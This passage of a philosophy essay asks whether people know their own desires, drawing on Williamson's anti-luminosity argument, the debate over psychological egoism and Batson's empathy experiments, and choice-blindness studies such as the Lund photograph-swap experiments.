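Williamson's argument concerns mental states, and Jenkins replies that it leaves open whether mental events and processes, such as making a judgement, are luminous. This reply suits Descartes better, because his claims about the will also concerned acts. Deciding to take another forkful is an act, while wanting to go on eating is a state that can fade. If Jenkins is right, Descartes may be able to keep his claim about the decision even if he has to give it up for the appetite.

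Goldstick answers Williamson with an argument about vagueness. Goldstick's example is pain, but the argument can also be applied to the diner. Near the end of the meal, it is unclear whether she wants to go on eating. On this view, that is because "wants to go on eating" can be made more precise in many ways, and she wants to go on eating in some of the resulting senses but not in others. It is logically possible that, in each sufficiently precise sense, she wants to eat only if she knows that she does. Her wanting and her knowledge would then stop together, so (4) would be false at that moment. She might be unable to *say* whether she still wanted to eat, but only because she lacked words for the precise senses.

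Williamson had considered a reply of this sort and objected that knowledge requires more reliability than belief requires confidence. So the diner could be only just hungry, and only just believe it, without knowing it. Goldstick doubts that we use the words "know" and "believe" precisely enough to guarantee such a gap. He says that when people speak of grounds for believing something that isn't yet known, they may mean only that the grounds aren't good enough for them to vouch for it.

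This reply is more promising for pain than for desire, because we seem to use "want" also for desires that people don't know they have. If a man absent-mindedly finishes the biscuits, we readily say he must have wanted them.

### Why infallibility survives

If Williamson is right and (4) is true, the diner has an appetite at some moment without knowing it. But it doesn't follow that she ever believes she has an appetite when she doesn't, and infallibility rules out only that kind of mistake. The table shows two diners whose appetites both end just after *t*3000.

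| Moments | Wants to go on eating? | A cautious diner | A confident diner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t*0 to *t*2990 | Yes | Knows that she does | Knows that she does |
| *t*2991 to *t*3000 | Yes | Has no belief either way | Believes that she does, but not reliably enough to know it |
| *t*3001 to *t*3600 | No | Doesn't believe that she does | Doesn't believe that she does |

Neither diner ever has a false belief about her appetite, and both fit (4), because each still wants to eat at the moment after her knowledge ends. The confident diner has a true belief about her appetite for as long as the appetite lasts, so the argument doesn't refute the weaker form of self-intimation, on which a person who has a desire at least believes that she has it. Two people who make no mistakes don't prove infallibility, which is the claim that mistakes are impossible. The clerk is a better candidate for a counterexample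 to infallibility, if Russell is right about him.

Lasting aims fade too, though more slowly than the diner's appetite, so this kind of ignorance may matter even if the diner's lasts only a moment. If a woman's wish to be a doctor fades over ten years, it takes about as many days to fade as the diner's appetite takes seconds. She could ask herself every morning whether she still wanted to be a doctor, and if Williamson is right, on at least one morning she would want to be one without knowing it.

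## Lincoln and the pigs: hidden self-interest behind helping

According to an old story, Abraham Lincoln once told a fellow passenger on a coach that people who do good always do it out of selfishness. As they argued, the coach crossed a bridge over a slough, and they saw a sow making a terrible noise because her piglets had got into the mud and were about to drown. Lincoln called to the driver to stop, ran back and lifted the piglets onto the bank. When the passenger asked where selfishness came into that, Lincoln answered that it was "the very essence of selfishness", because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow worrying.

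Lincoln was defending psychological egoism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the thesis that all our ultimate desires are for our own benefit. Egoists agree that he wanted to save the piglets, but they think he wanted this only as a means to his own benefit. If they are right, anyone who believes she wants another person's good for its own sake is wrong about what she ultimately wants, though not about wanting to help.

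MIT's *Problems of Philosophy*, a set of course notes, pairs the story with one that John Aubrey told about Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes gave sixpence to an old beggar and explained that the beggar's misery pained him, and that his alms "doth also ease me". The word "also" matters because a person can want to help a beggar both for the beggar's sake and for his own. An egoist has to say that Hobbes wanted to help only for his own sake.

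Lincoln can't prove his point just by observing that he felt better afterwards. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) distinguish the claim that people always aim at pleasure from the claim that reaching an aim always brings pleasure. Even if the second claim is true, the pleasure may be a by-product. In the MIT notes' analogy, we also get a little older with every desire we satisfy, but that doesn't mean all desires are desires to get older.

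But his critics can't use the story to refute him either. Joel Feinberg, who retells it, thinks Lincoln must have wanted the pigs to be well, or their danger would not have disturbed him. Bishop Butler had argued similarly in 1726 that we enjoy eating food and not swallowing stones because we already have an appetite for food. The reply in the MIT notes is that the sight of the pigs may simply have caused Lincoln discomfort, just as a car alarm can spoil someone's evening although she doesn't care what happens to the car.

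### What Lincoln could find by looking inward

Most people would answer the egoist from their own experience. A woman who sits up all night with a sick friend finds that she is worried about her friend and isn't thinking about her own comfort. Elliott Sober thinks her experience doesn't refute egoism, because nobody has shown that introspection accurately reveals ultimate motives. Egoists say people have self-interested motives they don't notice, so they would expect her to find none. Her report counts against them only if we have reason to think she would have noticed such a motive if she had one.

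The same doubt applies to Lincoln's report. He was trying to win an argument, so he may have had a reason to invent a discreditable motive. We tend to believe people who admit to one because they seem to have no such reason. Batson and Shaw allow that a person may believe her motive is altruistic when it is egoistic, or egoistic when it is altruistic. An appeal to unconscious motives doesn't favour the egoist, because some of those motives might be altruistic.

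So far this is only a reason to withhold trust until someone has tested introspection. Sober's definition of wanting something solely as a means suggests a more specific reason for doubt:

1. Lincoln's desire to save the piglets is ultimate only if it is false that he has it *only because* he believes that saving them will bring him something else he wants.
2. "Because" refers here to a cause. If the desire is purely instrumental, the belief keeps it going, and he would lose the desire if he lost the belief.
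3. By introspection, Lincoln can find the desire, the belief and his discomfort, but not whether the belief is what keeps the desire going.
4. So he can't know by introspection alone that the desire is ultimate.

Lincoln can be certain that he wants to save the piglets and that he expects to feel better for it, and still not know whether he would want to save them if he expected to feel no better. Similarly, someone looking at a shelf on three brackets can see all the brackets but would have to take one away to find out whether it bears any weight.

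The third step is the questionable one. Sober's driver seems to know immediately that she wants to drive because she wants bread. She may have just consciously worked out how to get some. People can surely learn in this way that a desire is instrumental. Learning that a desire is ultimate is harder, because a person may have forgotten the reasoning that led to a desire, or never have been conscious of it. Saying that she wants something for its own sake also means denying that this desire depends entirely on *any* other, including desires she doesn't know about.

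Descartes could accept all this, since he claimed only that people perceive their acts of will, and Lincoln certainly perceived that he was willing to get down from the coach.

### A pill for peace of mind

Lincoln might reply that he doesn't need to perceive the cause, because he can work out what he would do without it. The MIT notes describe an imaginary pill that would have quietened his worry with less trouble than helping the pigs. He wanted only relief if he would have taken it and left them to drown, but something else if he would have refused. The notes conclude that, given what we know of Lincoln, he probably wouldn't have taken it.

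This is the strongest reply to the causal argument, and many people would find it convincing in their own case. A father whose daughter is missing would be appalled if someone offered him a pill to stop him worrying about her. He wants her found, and it seems perverse to tell him that he really wants to feel calm.

But he hasn't taken the pill when he considers the offer. The thought of his daughter alone and of himself not caring is painful now, and he can avoid that pain by refusing. An egoist can therefore explain his refusal, like his wish to find his daughter, as a way of avoiding distress. The pill also removes only one benefit. Like the student who imagined medicine without its rewards, he may have missed another, such as being able to think of himself as a good father.

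The MIT notes base their claim about what Lincoln would do on what he was like, which his fellow passenger could also have known. Lincoln would have had more evidence, since he remembered more of his own life, but he would still have been predicting his behaviour in a situation he had never faced. Such a prediction can be well founded and may even amount to knowledge, but it is open to the ordinary errors of prediction and isn't a report of something he has observed in himself.

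The test is more informative when the answer is unwelcome. Suppose a woman visits her uncle every week. If she finds that she would gladly take a pill to remove her guilt and stay at home, she has probably learned that she doesn't visit for his sake. If she finds that she would refuse the pill, she has some evidence that she cares about him, but she also has a motive for wanting that answer.

### Changing the circumstances

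Batson and Shaw think that people often discover one another's ultimate goals without relying on what anyone says those goals are. In their example, the music-loving Suzie is unusually attentive one morning to her colleague Frank, who is plain but well off. Frank wonders whether she likes him or hopes he will take her to a concert. At lunchtime she finds two concert tickets from her father in her mail. If she then walks coolly past Frank to invite John, Frank can conclude that she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

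The method is to list the goals that might explain what someone does, then change her circumstances so that she can reach one of them without the others. The imagined pill was meant to do this for Lincoln, but Suzie really has the tickets, and she might also learn something about herself from having them.

C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, applied this method to helping. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy for someone in need produces an ultimate desire for that person's good. By empathy he means feelings such as compassion and tenderness, which In-Mind's *Altruism* describes as feeling *for* another person rather than feeling *as* she does. He distinguishes it from personal distress, such as alarm and anxiety. Egoists can agree that empathy makes people more helpful, but they may say that empathy is unpleasant and that people help to stop feeling it.

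If people who feel empathy help in order to end their own unpleasant feeling, they should help less when they can easily leave, since leaving would end the feeling with less effort. If they want the other person's good for its own sake, leaving won't achieve that.

Batson and his colleagues tested this in 1981. Students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random while she did a task. Elaine was working for the experimenters, who had recorded the scene in advance. In the recording, she showed obvious distress and said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student watching whether they would take her place.

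The experimenters told some students that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused, and told others that they could leave if they did. They also gave each student a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that made her values and interests look either very similar to the student's or very different. Dennis Krebs had found that people react more strongly to the pain of someone who resembles them, so Batson's group used similarity to produce empathy.

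| Empathy and escape | Prediction if people help only to end their own distress | Prediction if empathy makes them want Elaine's good for its own sake | Students who agreed to take the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, easy to leave | Little helping | Little helping | 18% |
| Low empathy, hard to leave | More helping | More helping | 64% |
| High empathy, easy to leave | Little helping | Much helping | 91% |
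| High empathy, hard to leave | Much helping | Much helping | 82% |

The two hypotheses make different predictions only about the students who felt high empathy and could easily leave. Nearly all of them helped, as Batson had predicted. Each group had only eleven students, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, further experiments with other kinds of need and other ways of making escape easy produced the same pattern.

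One experiment in 1983 didn't fit the pattern. Batson's group told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who felt a good deal of empathy then tended to leave if they could. This is compatible with altruism, because a person can want someone's good for its own sake and want even more to avoid pain. So a failure to help doesn't refute the hypothesis when helping requires a large sacrifice, and the hypothesis is easier to test when the sacrifice is fairly small.

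Even a perfect experiment of this sort would leave each student uncertain about her own motives, because Batson compared groups and each student was in only one of them. Two of the eleven students who felt little empathy and could leave also agreed to take the shocks, so a student who helped can't tell from the results whether empathy moved her or whether she would have helped anyway.

### Guilt, disapproval and reward

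Leaving the room may not end a person's distress. Someone who walked away from her mother in grave distress would expect to keep thinking about her. If the students who felt empathy for Elaine expected the same, they could have helped for their own comfort, even though they were free to leave. Stocks and colleagues tested this possibility in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could escape the memory as well as the scene. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants believed that escaping the memory would be fairly easy.

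Another possibility is that people who feel empathy are more afraid of what others will think of them if they refuse to help. In an experiment that Batson's group published in 1986, students read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student hoping to find a friend. The experimenters asked some students to imagine how she felt, in order to produce empathy, and asked others to read objectively and attend to her technique. All of them then had an unexpected chance to spend time with her.

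Some students had reason to believe nobody would find out if they refused. They received the notes in a sealed envelope, returned their answers in another, and read that Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. Others knew that both Janet and the experimenter would find out. If fear of disapproval explained the effect of empathy, that effect should have disappeared when refusals were secret. But students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time in both conditions.

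Guilt is harder to rule out as a motive, because people can feel it in secret. In experiments published in 1988, Batson and colleagues gave some participants a good excuse for not helping, for example by telling them that most people before them had declined. Participants with little empathy used the excuse, but those with more empathy still helped at a high rate, which would be unexpected if they were mainly trying to avoid guilt.

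The same series of studies also tested whether empathic people help for a reward, the pleasure of having helped. If they do, they should be less pleased when somebody else solves the problem first. Batson's group found that their mood improved about as much either way, so they seem to have cared more about the result than about producing it themselves.

Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson were not satisfied by experiments of this kind. Brunero (2002) reports in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations* that they thought an egoist could always propose another internal reward, such as a warm feeling or the avoidance of a painful memory. They agreed that Batson had refuted some simple forms of egoism, but did not agree that more complicated forms must fail too.

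They also rejected the view that a desire for a warm feeling counts as altruism. They imagined a heroin addict who can get the drug only by helping others. He helps a great deal, but nobody would call him an altruist, and they saw no reason to apply the word to someone who helps for a pleasure that her own brain supplies.

Their complaint has some merit, but it doesn't show that egoism and altruism are equally well supported. Each new reward the egoist proposes has to explain the results that ruled out the earlier ones. An egoist who appeals first to distress, then to reputation and then to guilt makes a different claim each time, and if those claims keep turning out false, that counts against her view.

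### When the other person seems like oneself

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people who empathize with someone come to feel at one with her, and that this feeling of oneness makes them help. They measured it by asking participants to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to rate how readily they would use "we" for themselves and the other person. The psychologist Melvin Lerner had joked that if the boundary between two people disappears, our kindness is for "our own sweet, innocent selves". In that case, it is unclear whether helping the other person is altruism or self-interest.

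But the circles don't measure the kind of identity the egoist needs. Suppose Sophia, at thirty, saves money so that she will be comfortable at seventy. She is looking after herself, because she will still be the same person at seventy, however much her character changes. A participant who feels close to a stranger, or very like her, doesn't normally think that she *is* the stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joshua May's remark that someone who really believed she existed in two separate bodies would be delusional.

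The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a weaker version, on which people only blur the distinction between themselves and others, and objects that their behaviour should then show the same confusion. If Lincoln had been unsure of the difference between himself and the piglets, we would expect him to have hesitated, for example, over whether to lift himself or them out of the mud.

Cialdini's group also reported three studies in which oneness accounted for the helping and empathy made no contribution of its own. This claim doesn't depend on people confusing themselves with the person they help. Batson and colleagues replied in the same year that the studies had methodological problems, and reported two experiments without these problems in which empathy did make a difference. In 2018, McAuliffe and colleagues ran a preregistered online study of 680 people and found clear support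 for the link between empathy and helping. This was reassuring because psychologists had failed to replicate many findings from small samples. But it doesn't settle the argument with the egoists, since most of them accept the link and dispute only the motive.

### What else could explain the helping

Batson concluded, a little tentatively, that no known egoistic explanation could account for all the evidence, and that altruism was the remaining explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he made more progress in forty years than philosophers had made in two thousand by argument and anecdote, but it doesn't accept that he has proved his case.

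One reason is that many people believe a supernatural being knows what they do, even when sealed envelopes hide it from other people, and may punish them for it. If they also think punishment is more likely when they ignore someone they feel for, fear of it could explain why empathic students helped Janet in private. Experimenters have not systematically tested this explanation.

Refuting egoism would not prove altruism, since people can have ultimate desires that are neither egoistic nor altruistic. Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in a cathedral, though he doesn't expect to be there. In a more ordinary case, someone may help because she wants to do what is fair. Batson calls this motive principlism, and admitted in 2011 that there was no clear evidence for or against its being ultimate. People may also have an ultimate desire to follow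 the norms of their culture, many of which are not moral principles.

Some helping may not come from an ultimate desire. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) argue that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping has been rewarded before, or from an innate disposition that benefited their ancestors. If Lincoln had grown up pulling animals out of mud, he may have started toward the pigs out of habit, before he wanted anything in particular. Peace of mind would then be an explanation he came up with afterwards, like the false reasons people have given for their choices in experiments.

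Studies of young children provide some evidence on the other side. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that eighteen-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothespin an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy and no parent is watching. Some evidence suggests that rewarding them makes them less willing to help later. Children that young seem unlikely to be managing their reputations, though their parents may have rewarded them for helping. These studies control for selfish motives much less thoroughly than Batson's did.

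A student who sits with a lonely classmate may therefore be wrong about her motive in more ways than the egoist supposes. She may think she does it for the classmate when she actually does it to be fair, or because people in her family always do. She isn't being selfish in either case, but she is still mistaken about what she wants for its own sake.

### Parents who care and parents who like to feel good

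Having decided that experiments on behaviour couldn't settle the question, Sober and Wilson turned to evolution in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. They compared two mechanisms that might lead parents to look after their children. A hedonistic parent does whatever she believes will bring her the most pleasure and the least pain. An altruistic parent does whatever she believes will be best for her children. The argument, as Brunero presents it, goes roughly like this:

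1. Natural selection tends to favour a mechanism that makes parents look after their children reliably.
2. The hedonistic parent looks after a child only when she expects to feel better for it than for doing anything else.
3. What she expects to feel won't correspond perfectly to what the child needs, so she will sometimes neglect a child who needs her.
4. The altruistic parent acts on her belief about what the child needs, without this extra step.
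5. So the altruistic mechanism is more reliable, and more likely to have evolved.

The conclusion is about motives, not altruism in the biological sense. Biologists call an animal altruistic if it reduces its own fitness, roughly the number of its descendants, while raising another's. A mother who feeds her own baby normally increases her fitness, but she can still want the baby's good for its own sake.

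Brunero objects that natural selection can act only on what parents do. A parent might always do what she believes is best for her children, but follow this policy only because it spares her guilt and gives her a warm feeling. Brunero calls her mechanism EGO-ALT. It produces the same behaviour as the altruistic mechanism, so it was equally likely to evolve. If Sober and Wilson reply that the behaviour would differ somewhere, psychologists could look for the difference, and the appeal to evolution would be unnecessary.

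This objection is less damaging than it looks, because Brunero also distinguishes wanting something as a means from having a desire that is itself a means. Alice wants her father to be healthy because she believes that his health will make her mother happy. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and having this desire happens to give him a warm feeling, though he has no belief about that. Only Alice wants her father's health as a means. The heroin addict, who helps people because he believes it will get him heroin, is like Alice, but most people who enjoy helping are more like Barry.

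If the EGO-ALT parent doesn't believe that caring for her children will bring her the warm feeling, then on Sober's definition her desire for their good isn't instrumental, and she wants it for its own sake. If she does believe this, and it is the only reason she wants their good, she should lose interest when she stops expecting the feeling, which would make her unreliable in the way Sober and Wilson described. So it is hard to make her both a real egoist and as dependable as an altruist.

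The argument still doesn't show what moves a particular mother. It raises the probability that human beings can have ultimate desires for their children's good, but a mother who has such a desire may get up tonight only because she can't bear the noise. Lincoln helped piglets rather than his own children, and although Sober and Wilson believed that their argument extended to other kinds of care, its first premise is much less obvious in those cases.

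### Whether evolved minds know what they care about

The essayist Nate Soares draws a more general conclusion from evolution, that none of us knows exactly what we care about. Soares thinks there are facts about what a person cares about, but "you don't get to know them all". Human values came from a long process full of accidents, which gave us a taste for salt and fat where a designer might have given us a desire to eat healthily. It would be surprising if such values had a short description. People also have a strong incentive to believe that their values are simple, so Soares is suspicious of anyone who claims to have found a short description.

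For example, someone might say she cares only about satisfying preferences. An old friend of hers eats a sandwich that unexpectedly alters his mind, and now he wants only to stare at a white wall without interruption. Soares would press a button to restore the friend, out of loyalty to the person he used to be. If she would press it too, she apparently cares about something besides satisfying preferences.

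This argument is persuasive against people who think they have a complete list of their ultimate desires, but much less so against someone who claims to know one of them. A person can't list all the words she knows, but she can be quite sure that "pig" is one of them. Soares concedes that we have a great deal of evidence about our values, and that most of the time we prefer pleasure to pain and joy to sadness.

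Raising a doubt about a single desire requires a further claim about what self-knowledge is for. A parent who wants her child's good for its own sake will feed the child whether or not she knows that this desire is ultimate. If knowing it made no difference to how well she looked after the child, selection for good parenting would not have favoured the knowledge. But it might have been useful for planning, making promises and deciding whom to live with, since someone who could tell which of her attachments would last if her circumstances changed would probably do these things better. This is a reason to expect that people have some ability to recognize their ultimate desires, but not that the ability is infallible.

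## The swapped photograph: experiments in which people misreport their choices

Psychologists can test part of that ability by asking people about choices they have just made. Someone who points to one of two photographs and explains her choice a few seconds later has had little time to forget it and no obvious reason to deceive herself. Yet researchers at Lund University in Sweden found that people in this position often explain a choice they didn't make, without noticing.

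### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues told 120 volunteers that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. An experimenter held up two photographs of women, and the volunteer pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across to the volunteer. For some pairs, the experimenter then asked why the volunteer had chosen that face.

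Each volunteer saw fifteen pairs. In three of them, the experimenter had hidden a copy of each photograph behind the other. When the volunteer pointed to one woman, the experimenter slid across the hidden photograph of the other woman and covered the original with a sleeve. The volunteer then had to say why they preferred the face they had just turned down.

The researchers excluded two volunteers who saw how a clumsily performed trick worked. The other 118 noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time. In interviews afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped photographs. They counted each correctly identified swap as detected, even if the person also picked out unswapped photographs. Even with these included, the volunteers detected no more than 26% of the swaps.

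Similar faces and short viewing times don't fully explain why people missed the swaps. People noticed no more swaps when the two faces were very different than when they were more alike. Volunteers who could look for as long as they liked noticed somewhat more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but even with dissimilar faces they noticed at most 27% at the time. Of the volunteers who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had played such a trick on them.

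Most of them had no trouble giving reasons. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account of one's reasons or choices without noticing that one has made it up. In the clearest cases, volunteers mentioned something that only the second woman had. For example, someone who had pointed to a blonde woman might say they had chosen her for her dark hair. Other volunteers gave a reason that fitted only the woman they had chosen, such as her smile, while holding a photograph of somebody solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others.

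Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the trick with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. One participant said the woman in the photograph "reminds me of a friend", and another said, "I like big eyes". The researchers counted the kinds of words in people's explanations and used a computer to compare their meanings. They found very few differences between explanations of choices people had made and explanations of choices they had not made.

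Such results don't establish the radical reading that people confabulate even when they explain their real choices, though the 2005 paper mentions this possibility. Similarly, false memories can sound as detailed as true ones, but that doesn't make all memories false. And a woman who says she likes big eyes may be right about her taste and wrong only in thinking that it led her to choose this photograph.

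Most people who didn't mention a swap were probably unaware of it, rather than too polite to say so. The Lund group later measured people's pupils during a computer version of the task. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and they widened more when people detected a swap than when there was no swap. When people didn't report a swap, their pupils behaved as they did in trials without one.

### Jam, tea and moral opinions

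Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so the group tried other choices. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked supermarket customers to choose between two jams or two teas, then to sample their choice again and explain it. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider inside, so the researchers could turn a jar over and offer the customer what she had rejected. Customers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or when one tea smelled of mango and the other of Pernod. According to *The Psychologist*, trying to increase the customers' motivation made no difference.

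The group also reversed people's answers to questions about morality and politics. In a 2012 study of moral issues that Swedes were then debating, people detected about half of the reversals. In another study, conducted a week before a national election, the trick strongly influenced how people said they would vote. These results are harder to dismiss as carelessness about trivial choices, although agreeing with a moral claim isn't the same as wanting something.

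Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found the opposite mistake. People got the face they wanted, but apparently through the wrong movement, and they rejected it with great confidence. Their later preferences changed too. This suggests that people judge what they chose partly by what they think their hand did, as well as by what they prefer.

Choice blindness, as the researchers call the effect, must have limits. Hall and Johansson (2009), in *Choice Blindness*, accept that a bride would notice if someone switched the groom at the altar. The photograph task also gave volunteers no reason to be on their guard, and according to the 2005 paper, most people would have spotted the swaps if asked to watch for them. The experiments therefore show what people miss when they are not checking. That may reassure a Cartesian, whose claim is about what people can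 know when they attend carefully to their own minds.

### How a false belief about a choice changes later choices

Suppose a volunteer has just explained why she likes a face she rejected. If she sees both faces again, she may go back to the one she first chose, or she may stay with the one she believes she chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested this with 40 people, in four stages:

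1. Each person chose between the faces in fifteen pairs. For six pairs she also had to explain her choice, and for three of those six the experimenter swapped the photographs.
2. After each explanation, she rated both faces for attractiveness on a ten-point scale.
3. She saw all fifteen pairs again and chose again, this time without swaps.
4. She rated every face separately.

| First choice | How often people chose the same face again |
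|---|---|
| No swap | 93.3% |
| Swap, all cases | 56.6% |
| Swap that the person detected | 82.5% |
| Swap that the person did not detect | 43.8% |

More than half of the time, people who missed a swap later chose the face they had originally rejected. Their ratings shifted too. Just after explaining their choice, they rated the rejected face slightly above the one they had chosen, whereas without a swap they rated the chosen face about one and a half points above the other. By the end of the experiment the original favourite was ahead again, but by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.2 points without a swap.

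The last two rows of the table exaggerate the effect of being fooled, because people with a strong preference are probably more likely to notice a swap. The second row avoids this problem by including everybody, and the drop from 93.3% to 56.6% is still large.

A second experiment tested whether people came to like the rejected face simply because they had looked at it for longer. The researchers openly handed 20 people the photograph they had rejected and asked them to look at it for ten seconds. These people still chose their original favourite 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for another 20 people who received their rejected photographs through the card trick. Looking for longer may have had some influence on people's later choices, but a false belief about what they had first chosen had more.

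Psychologists had claimed since the 1950s that people come to like what they choose, but the usual evidence was flawed. In a typical experiment, people rated some paintings, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated them all again. They usually rated the chosen painting higher the second time. Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that this rise also appears when people choose after both ratings, when the choice can't have affected either. It appears because ratings are imprecise and a choice gives further evidence of what the person liked all along. The card trick avoids this problem because the experimenter decides what people will believe they chose.

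Goldstick argues that believing one wants something can itself be a way of wanting it. The experiment bears on this argument but suggests something different, that a false belief about the past can *cause* a want. The volunteer believed she had chosen this woman, and that belief seems to have given her a preference she didn't have before. Hall and Johansson imagine her reasoning, "I chose this, I publicly said so, therefore I must like it". If she reasons like this, her belief that she likes the face is false, or nearly so, when she forms it, and becomes true soon afterwards. Baker described the same sequence, and Russell's jilted man travelled round the world because of a desire that began in this way.

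The student who told her family at sixteen that she wanted to be a doctor may have come to want it in a similar way, by remembering that she said it and inferring that she must have meant it. But her preference would have to last through medical school, much longer than the short experiment in which the volunteers' new preferences were tested. The best evidence of a longer effect comes from Sharot and colleagues, who told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash past too quickly to read and asked them to choose one. The screen showed only meaningless symbols, and the researchers then told people which destination they had "chosen". People later rated that destination more highly, and some of these changes lasted up to three years.

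Perhaps the volunteers in Lund had no initial preference. Johansson and colleagues reply that people who saw no swap chose the same face again 93.3% of the time. But these people also believed, correctly, that they had chosen that face. If such a belief can make people prefer a face they had rejected, it can surely strengthen a weak preference for one they had chosen. So the figure may overstate how firm the original preferences were. A volunteer could have been right about slightly preferring one face at first, and right again later about preferring the other.

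### Four identical pairs of stockings

The Lund experiments grew out of an older dispute about whether people know why they choose what they do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When people explain a choice, they usually rely on a theory about what would plausibly cause such a choice, and they are right when the theory fits the case.

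In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers in a shop and asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried glance that suggested they thought the interviewer was mad.

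In another study in the paper, students who had memorized the word pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Hardly any of them mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson also discuss Latané and Darley's finding that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are more witnesses. The participants persistently denied that the other witnesses had influenced them, so people can fail to notice what causes them to help even when their motives are not in question.

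Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have caused the choices. People may have looked at the stockings from left to right, moving on whenever the next pair seemed as good as the last. If so, this rule led them to choose stockings on the right, and they were correct to deny that position itself had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested something similar, and they also admitted that some people might have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

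But if people were following such a rule, they should have mentioned it, and they talked about quality instead. A philosopher who commented on Newell and Shanks argues that because the pairs were identical, shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of them, and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Since there was no reason for introspection to find, concluding that it is unreliable would be like testing colour vision in the dark. People may report their reasons much more accurately when they have some.

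That seems right, but it doesn't explain why so few shoppers noticed that they had no reason. A person with good access to her own reasons should be able to notice this. The swapped photographs are harder to explain, since those volunteers may well have had a reason for their real choice and still gave a reason for the choice they hadn't made. Sher and Winkielman (2014) also reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences in general.

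*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the deciding itself, and that only the deciding is a proper object of introspection. A shopper may know that she is settling on the fourth pair without knowing what led her to it, just as someone can know that she has a headache without knowing what caused it. Descartes, who was cautious about where volitions come from, would have welcomed this distinction.

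### A drink after a hidden smile

Neither the shoppers nor the volunteers in Lund seem to have had a desire that they failed to notice. Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, come closer to describing one. They argue that a positive or negative reaction, which they call unconscious "liking", can affect what a person later consumes without her feeling anything.

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tested this idea on 39 students. The students said how thirsty they were, then sorted faces on a screen into men and women. Just before each face, another appeared for 16 milliseconds with a happy, angry or neutral expression. The students could not consciously recognize these hidden faces, and did no better than chance when they later had to pick them out from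 pairs. After sorting the faces, they poured themselves as much of a fruit-flavoured drink as they liked.

The researchers estimated that thirsty students poured about 79 millilitres and drank 46 after hidden happy faces, and poured 37 and drank 12 after hidden angry ones. The faces had no such effect on students who weren't thirsty, and they didn't change how pleasant or aroused anyone reported feeling, even when asked immediately afterwards.

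A second experiment counts against describing this as a desire to drink that the students didn't feel. The researchers gave 29 students a single sip and asked how much more they wanted. Thirsty students asked for about half a cup after happy faces and only a sip or two after angry ones, so they knew that they wanted more. But they apparently didn't feel the pleasant reaction that made them want it. The hidden faces made no difference to how the thirsty students rated themselves on twenty feelings, such as excitement and irritation.

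*Affective realism*, in How Emotions Are Made, disputes even this conclusion. On its account, the students did feel something and were unaware only of where the feeling came from and how it influenced them. The ratings make this harder to believe, since a felt change in mood should have appeared in at least one of them. But with so few students, the researchers could easily have missed a small change. On either account, the students didn't know what had made them want the drink.

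### The Cartesian reply

A defender of Descartes can therefore say that nobody in these experiments was wrong about what she wanted for its own sake at the moment she was asked.

| Experiment | What people got wrong or missed | A mistake about a present desire? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped photographs, jam and tea | Which one they had chosen shortly before, and so why they chose it | Only if they still preferred the other one while praising this one |
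| Choosing between the faces again | Which face they had chosen the first time | No; many had come to prefer the other face |
| Stockings | What caused their choice | No; the question was about quality |
| Drink after hidden faces | What made them want more, and perhaps a pleasant reaction to it | No; they said they wanted more |

Descartes never claimed that people remember their acts of will perfectly, and he named reliance on memory as a common cause of error. The photograph trick exploits that reliance. Perhaps the volunteers had formed only a vague impression of the face they chose, or the second photograph replaced that face in their memory. The 2005 paper does not settle the mechanism, but on either explanation a volunteer could have known what she was choosing as she pointed.

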